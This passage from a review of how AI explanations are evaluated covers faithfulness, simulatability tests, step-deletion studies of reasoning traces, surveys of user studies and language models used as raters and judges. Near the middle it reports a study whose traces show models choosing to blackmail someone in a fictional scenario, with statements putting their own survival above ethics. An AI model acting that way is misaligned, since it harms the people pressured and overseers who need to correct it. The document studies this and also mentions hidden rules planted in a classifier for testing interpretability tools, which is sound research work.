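
Their argument takes only a few lines and has four steps:

1. An explanation is faithful if it matches what made the system produce its output.
2. To judge whether the two match, a person has to know what made the system produce its output.
3. People who need an explanation don't know this. If they did, the explanation would be unnecessary.
4. Their judgement must therefore rest on something else, such as how convincing the explanation is.

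Researchers can't avoid the problem by asking people to write correct explanations for comparison, because those people don't know the system's reasons either. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring explanations against the right answers to the task, because these show what the system should have done, not what it did.

Two imaginary loan systems illustrate the argument. One refuses anyone who earns less than $40,000, and the other refuses anyone who lives on one side of the river. As in the lender's records described earlier, the past applicants from that side are exactly the ones who earn less than $40,000, so the two systems have made identical decisions. Both send the same letter, which gives insufficient income as the reason. The letter is unfaithful for the second system, because that system decides by where applicants live, but it is faithful for the first.

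A reader who sees only an application, the decision and the letter sees the same thing in both cases. If 80% of readers answer yes to "Did the system refuse her because of her income?" for one system, 80% will also answer yes for the other. So 80% will be right about the first system and 20% about the second, an average of 50%. Any other percentage of yes answers gives the same average. Discrimination (d′) is therefore zero, and neither better wording nor more readers can raise it.

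### What a reader can learn from more cases

The third step is the weak point because it depends on knowledge of a system being all or nothing. A person can know enough to catch a false explanation and still need explanations. Applications that are exceptions to the pattern give users this partial knowledge.

| Application | Income system | Postcode system |
|---|---|---|
| $31,000, refused side of the river | Refuses | Refuses |
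| $52,000, other side | Approves | Approves |
| $45,000, refused side | Approves | Refuses |
| $31,000, other side | Refuses | Approves |

If 5% of future applicants resemble the last two rows, a reader who follows 20 decisions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such applicant, and a reader who follows 60 has a 95% chance. If no such person applies, following decisions won't help, but a reader who can submit invented applications needs only one that resembles those rows.

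The objection therefore narrows the argument but does not refute it. People can judge whether an explanation is faithful if they have other evidence about the system. In most surveys, participants lack this evidence because they see only a few outputs and cannot change the inputs.

Whether the two loan systems count as different depends on which inputs we use to compare them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, the two systems would count as the same if we compared them only on past applicants. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the assumption does not hold for language models, which can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

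### Predicting what the system will do

Simulatability tests measure what people have learned about a system by asking them to predict its outputs, without asking them to judge the explanation. In the loan example, a reader who believes the letter will predict that the lender approves an applicant with $45,000 from the refused side. That prediction is right for the income system and wrong for the postcode system, and the researcher can check it by running the system.

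*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two versions of this test with 32 undergraduates. The systems classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a system's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted its outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the system would do after a change to an input, first without and then with an explanation of its original output. The system was wrong in half the cases, so students could not succeed just by giving the correct answer to each case.

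Two of the paper's 20 comparisons showed a significant improvement. Explanations that listed the most influential features raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and those that showed a similar case raised it by 10 points on the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so this is modest evidence that the explanations helped.

Students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted correct answers. On the film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. At the upper end of that range, accuracy would differ by roughly 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings, so the experiment could have missed a useful relationship.

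The researchers told students to ignore whether the system's prediction was correct, and they report no significant difference in ratings between correct and incorrect predictions. But on the income data, explanations received an average rating of 5.09 for correct predictions and 4.64 for incorrect ones. With a reported margin of error of 0.27 for each, this gap may be real. If so, students' ratings of how well an explanation showed the system's reasons depended partly on whether the system was right.

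A language model's explanation can be true and still lead to false predictions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, now an old model, whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it wasn't. Across many such questions, about 80% of the predictions people drew from explanations matched the model's answers. This share did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

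Annotators sometimes disagreed about what an explanation implied. For example, some thought an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans showed how the model would answer a question about turtles and sharks, while others thought it did not. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation logically implied one. Agreement was still only moderate (a kappa of about 0.5) on general-knowledge questions, and it was lower on another task.

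Newer experiments often use language models as the predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations generally improved predictions, but that between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

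Those experiments mostly used short profiles, such as those of patients or employees. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended questions, where models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

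The result of any simulatability test depends on which new cases are used. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* took its cases from real data to keep them realistic. In the loan example, however, real applications would all preserve the link between income and postcode, so a reader who believed the false letter would predict every decision correctly.

A faithful explanation can also fail the simulatability test. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's internal numbers would describe it perfectly but would not help a person predict what it will do. Simulatability therefore measures whether readers learned something true about a system's behaviour, which overlaps with faithfulness but is not the same.

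### Asking which step mattered

Goldberg later helped design a test that asks people about a model's process and checks their answers against an experiment on the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked whether readers of a reasoning trace can tell which earlier steps influenced a later one. A step here is one sentence. If *q* is the problem, *M* is the model and *s*₁, *s*₂, … are the steps, then step *s*_c influences a later step *s*_t when

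M(*q*, all steps before *s*_t) ≉ M(*q*, all steps before *s*_t except *s*_c)

The symbol ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers deleted one earlier step, kept the rest and had the model rewrite a later step. They never deleted the step immediately before that one, because the model would probably have written the deleted step again.

The researchers set the model to always choose the most likely next word and used the same hardware throughout, so only the deletion could change the text. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded everything in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

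The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 school-level maths problems correctly. Each of the 50 questions showed a trace up to a target step and marked four earlier steps, only one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the replacement sentence began. The 80 participants all had university degrees and could earn bonuses for high scores. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question.

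Mean accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Participants with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did those who already knew about reasoning traces.

The 29.0% average combines accuracy of 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. With 80 people answering, 20.9% is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be bad luck, so people's intuitions tended to lead them away from the right answer on those questions. But each model supplied only about 25 questions, and other questions might have given different results. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 23% to 35%, which includes chance.

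On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of them (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which is not possible with 25 questions. Levy and colleagues call the consensus a shared illusion. But the 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 25 runs from 23% to 59%, so popular answers could be no better than guesses or right more than half the time.

Participants also rated how well they expected to do, from 1 to 5. Their ratings did not correlate with their accuracy (−0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.14). This rules out a strong link in this test, but scores were so close together that there was little difference for confidence to predict. If every participant had a 29% chance of getting each of the 50 questions right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6.

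### The sprint question

One published question is how far James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's trace begins as follows.

| Step | Content | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remarks that James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | Repeats the numbers in the problem, including 60 metres | B |
| 3 | Notes that it needs the weekly total | |
| 4 | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | C |
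| 5 | "First, let's understand the components here." | D |
| 6 | Repeats that he does three sprints, three times a week | |
| Target | "Each sprint is 60 meters." | |

The correct answer is C, a filler phrase, although B seems the natural choice because it contains the fact that the target step states. Without C, the model wrote a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find", but without B it still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres.

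Deleting B may have made no difference because the problem also gives the length of a sprint, so the model could still find the number there. Deleting a step shows only whether the model could do without it. If two steps contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing even if the model uses both.

Deleting C changed the model's next sentence. But the new sentence is another way to begin the same simple calculation, and nothing suggests that James's total would have changed. A reader who chose B would be wrong about the effect of the deletion but might correctly understand how the model solved the problem.

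Because the model always chooses the most likely word, such changes can look larger than they are. Suppose it gives "Each sprint" a probability of 40% and "So first" 38%, and deleting C reverses the two. The model now writes a different sentence, although the probabilities have hardly changed. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead measure the change in the log probability of the original text. Here, the change would be ln(0.38/0.40), or −0.05. If the deletion had reduced the probability from 40% to 1%, it would be −3.7. The yes-or-no criterion of Levy and colleagues could count both as changes.

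The paper prints eight questions for which at least half of the participants agreed on an answer. In the four they got right, the influential step contained a fact, a calculation or a method. In two of the four they got wrong, it was a filler phrase such as "Okay, let's see." These are only examples, but they suggest that people did worse when the right answer depended more on the flow of the text than on its content.

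### Different interventions, different answers

Other researchers test whether a step affects the final answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue its reasoning 50 times from each point in a trace and measured the share of continuations that reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the share after the step minus the share before it. In one trace, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The share did not change the first time, but it rose from about 52% to 94% the second time, when the model found a sign error.

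By this measure, important steps were rare, especially on easy problems, including those from the collection that Levy and colleagues used. The model that wrote the sprint trace would probably have reached the right total without writing any of the four marked steps, in which case none of them would count as important.

This measure also has a weakness, because it can miss steps that the model needs. A model might need to calculate that James runs nine sprints a week, but if it would always do so anyway, writing the calculation down doesn't raise its chance of success. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know which steps changed the likely outcome, not which steps the argument logically needs.

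Their results support the broader concern that a trace's text is a poor guide to which steps mattered. They asked language models, not people, to pick out the important steps, and the best model they tested without special training reached only about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the data allowed.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, give another reason for caution about single deletions. A model often brings back a deleted idea a few sentences later, so removing one sentence may not remove its influence. They therefore resampled the text until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They applied this method to traces in which models decided to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Some contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," which many readers would probably take as the motive. Removing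 such statements had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned it had a larger effect.

### Is the test a lower bound?

Levy and colleagues say their test gives a lower bound on how far people's understanding differs from the model's process. They reason that finding one influential step among four is easier than finding every influence in a trace. They also gave participants a hint, used simple problems and avoided deliberately misleading options. Someone reading a trace without this help should therefore make more mistakes.

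The reasoning holds for people trying to identify every effect of a deletion, but few users need to do that. A user who only wants to know whether the model used the 60 metres or guessed could answer correctly even after failing the sprint question. Simple problems may also have made the task harder in one way. If the model can solve a problem whatever it writes first, deletions may mainly change its phrasing, which readers have little reason to track. On a difficult problem, more steps affect the answer, and people might recognize some of them. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* shows that people are bad at predicting the effects of small deletions, but not that they misunderstand 71% of what a model does.

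### Fixing the true answer

Even so, Levy and colleagues had a correct answer, which ordinary ratings lack. They obtained it by changing the model's input and observing the result. Any direct question about a system's process needs such an answer.

The question also has to match the intervention. "Which step did the model rely on?" could refer to the model's next sentence, its final answer or the source of a fact, and each would need a different experiment. "Would the lender have approved her if she had lived across the river?" refers to one change the researcher can make. With a language model, the researcher has to run the original and changed versions many times and compare how often the answer changes. Both versions should include the request for an explanation, because Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that asking a model to explain itself can affect its answer.

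Researchers can also build a known cause into the system. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted hidden rules in an image classifier and tested whether explanation tools helped people discover them. One rule made the classifier more likely to label a picture "cellphone" if it contained a sandwich. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that people in the earlier work identified such rules 49% of the time when choosing from eight options, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They could do this because the tools produced pictures by probing the classifier itself, so a different rule would have led to different pictures. The two loan letters can't help people in this way, because they read the same whichever system sent them.

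## How researchers have used these measures, and what they have claimed from them

Planting a hidden rule in a system and testing whether people can find it takes a lot of work. Most papers about explainable AI report no tests on people, and many of the tests researchers do run only collect opinions.

### From expert systems to online surveys

In the 1970s, some expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, already explained their conclusions by listing the rules they had applied. These lists were faithful by design, and the open question was whether users could follow them. Neural networks contain no such list, so their explanations have to be estimates.

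In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) complain that designers of newer systems have often ignored four decades of research on what users need. For instance, many designers assume that "an explanation should be simple", build a system around that idea and never check whether it helps users.

Several members of this team, including Hoffman, had developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme also used measures other than satisfaction. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment by one of the programme's teams in which people played a version of the video game StarCraft II with AI helpers. The researchers recorded how well people played and what they believed about the AI. Both improved with explanations, and the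 team found no evidence of significant improvement without them.

Many researchers now recruit participants through websites that pay people for short tasks, which makes ratings cheap to collect. For *XAI-Arena* (2026), Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues paid 48 people £6.50 each to rate six explanations on eight qualities, a total of £312 for 2,304 ratings, before any fees.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

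Three papers have counted how many papers on explainable AI include a test on people: *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) and *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). Their results differ greatly, mainly because they counted different things.

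| Count by | Papers | Method | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced an explanation method at 12 large computer science conferences, 2014–2020 | Researchers read each paper | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI in the Scopus database | Keyword search, then researchers read 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2025 | A language model answered questions about each paper | 11% |

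The 0.7% is best treated as a minimum. Suh and colleagues read only papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Of the 237 relevant papers they found, 128 had tested an explanation on people. Their search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for such a test, so a paper that used only that term in its title or abstract would have counted as having no test. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten tests, the true share would be only 7%. That is still well below the other two counts, although those cover only large conferences.

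Moshkovitz and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to answer 20 questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. With 20 questions, perhaps one of those 25 answers concerned user studies, so the check is weak evidence for the 11% figure. They also found user studies in 19% of papers at a computer vision conference and 20% at a language processing conference. These percentages are consistent with 5 of 26 papers and 11 of 56, so they are rough too.

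The 22% and 11% figures come from different conferences and kinds of paper, so they don't show that testing on people has halved since 2020. Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers with user studies in their own sample stayed at around 20% from year to year. Only 23% of those user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

A paper can be good without a user study. Researchers who claim only that their explanations are faithful need to experiment on the system, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of the papers they counted reported tests of faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues cite critics who argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over explanations that better reflect the system.

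Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of papers offered only examples as evidence. This is harder to defend, because the researchers printed a few explanations that looked sensible and did no further evaluation, in effect rating their own work.

### What researchers conclude from people's opinions

Suh and colleagues found weak questions even in papers that included human participants. Many asked something like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others asked participants to choose between the new explanation and an alternative with obvious faults, such as grammatical errors. A favourable answer shows that people like the explanation or think they understand it, but the researchers used it to support the claim that their method makes a system explainable. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

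No one seems to have reliably counted the studies that use ratings alone. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that most user studies focus on topics such as satisfaction, but give no figure. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from earlier work. This makes their scores hard to compare. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those acknowledged the small sample as a limitation.

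People who use explanation methods in their own projects also rely on plausibility. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Fifteen had compared them with expert knowledge. This comparison can make a faithful explanation look wrong if the system's reasoning was odd. Five had not checked but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

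### Why ratings persist

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because such studies are slow and expensive, though they call this anecdotal. That is a plausible reason for not recruiting anyone, but a weaker one for asking recruited participants only for ratings, since other tests can also be done online.

Labarta and colleagues showed 139 people pictures with the correct label and an explanation of an image classifier's prediction, but hid the prediction itself. Participants had to say whether the classifier had been right, and guessing would have given 50% accuracy. They were right 70% of the time when the explanation was a short list of the classifier's confidence scores, and between 53% and 60% of the time with five kinds of heatmap. Each participant judged 24 pictures, which is more work than a short questionnaire but still a fairly small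 experiment.

A bigger attraction of ratings may be that researchers can collect them without knowing the correct answers. This is an inference, but it fits the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which 15 of the 34 respondents said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Labarta and colleagues could score their participants because image labels are known, but the reasons behind a classifier's choice are harder to establish.

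Reviewers' expectations probably matter too, although the evidence is indirect. Suh and colleagues urge reviewers to push back against papers that claim explainability with little or no evidence, which implies that reviewers often accept them. Precedent can also make a small study look adequate. *SimXAI* (2026), which tested two chatbots that answer questions about a model, justifies its sample of 30 people by citing earlier studies of similar systems. Besides collecting participants' ratings, it did measure whether they answered questions correctly.

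Some researchers also see satisfaction as a goal in itself, and Shymanski and colleagues call questionnaires a very direct way to measure it.

### The search for common measures

In spring 2025, twenty researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to develop shared ways of evaluating AI explanations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report that the field lacked consistent measures of how explanations affect people, including their understanding, satisfaction and trust. One participant had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explainable AI, many of which overlapped or had several names.

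The group proposed measuring opinions and behaviour together. Researchers would ask people how well they understand a system and test their understanding, to see whether they were overconfident. They would also ask people how much they trust the system and observe how much they rely on it.

The group also wanted researchers to check whether an explanation is faithful before showing it to users, by altering the factors it names and seeing whether the output changes. The refusal letter would have failed this check.

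The group's recommendation for auditing fits poorly with its others. It listed self-reported trust among the most important measures and wrote that the auditor should believe that they trust the system. But a good explanation can give an auditor reason to trust a system less, as with the bail classifier.

The seminar produced working definitions and sample experiment designs but no standard questionnaire or test, and there is little sign that one has appeared since. In 2026, Fleischhauer and colleagues used eight questions they had chosen themselves, while *SimXAI* used an 11-item usability scale.

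### Language models as raters

If people's ratings are slow to collect and vary from one person to the next, a language model could supply them instead. Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, rate thousands of explanations from 1 to 7 while playing roles such as a manager or an end user. One question was "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?"

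To validate the model's ratings, the researchers compared them with those of 48 human participants. Four explanations rated on eight qualities gave 32 pairs of averages, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with the explanations. If people and the model both tend to give higher marks for clarity than for transparency, the correlation rises even if they disagree about which explanation is clearer.

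Each quality had only four explanations to compare. For faithfulness, the correlation between the model's and the participants' rankings was 0.80, but two random orderings of four items agree at least that well one time in six. For how much an explanation helps people act, the correlation was −0.89, so the two rankings were nearly opposite.

Even perfect agreement would only have shown that GPT-5.4 rates faithfulness as people do. Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared some of its ratings with a deletion test, which removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. The correlation was −0.13, so explanations that did better on the test did not tend to get higher faithfulness ratings, though deletion tests have faults of their own. The prompt named the method behind each explanation, and differences between methods accounted for about 87% of the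 variation in the faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 could have been rating the methods' reputations.

The ratings correlated strongly, at up to 0.75, with how stable an explanation stayed when the input changed slightly, but a stable explanation can be consistently wrong. Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using models to screen large numbers of explanations and decide which ones to test on people.

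### Plausible explanations mislead models too

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether explanations sway models that act as judges. Fourteen models each received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. The researchers changed only the explanation given with each answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote both the answers and the explanations.

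The main set had 180 questions, 96 with wrong answers and 84 with right ones. The table gives averages across the 14 judges, with d′ (discrimination) and c (leaning) calculated from those averages.

| Explanation shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
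| Reasoning written along with the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% | 0.62 | −0.88 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 0.62 | −0.84 |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when given a plain justification and 13.8 points less often when given reasoning. Arguments built with 41 persuasion techniques had no more effect than the plain justification. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

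Persuasive explanations could sway the judges even on questions they could answer themselves. On another 70 easy questions, the judges gave the right answer 93% of the time on their own. They rejected 84% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 77% of those that came with a persuasive one.

The averages combine models with very different results. When the eight open models, all fairly small, saw explanations, their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average, but the conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0. Researchers would therefore have to test the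 model and prompt they planned to use.

Whether these models can replace human participants depends on what researchers want to learn. If they want to know whether an answer is correct, many of these models are poor substitutes for an answer key, since a plausible explanation can change their verdict. If they want to know whether an explanation will mislead people, they need a model that is misled by the same explanations as people are. Cai and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with people judging the same answers.

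Models and people may not make the same mistakes. Empty explanations made the model judges slightly stricter, whereas people who saw them in the diet app were more trusting. But the tasks were very different, and Lukassen and colleagues found that empty explanations raised the confidence of other models. Before replacing participants with models, researchers would need to give both the same mixture of true, false and empty explanations and check whether they accept the same ones.
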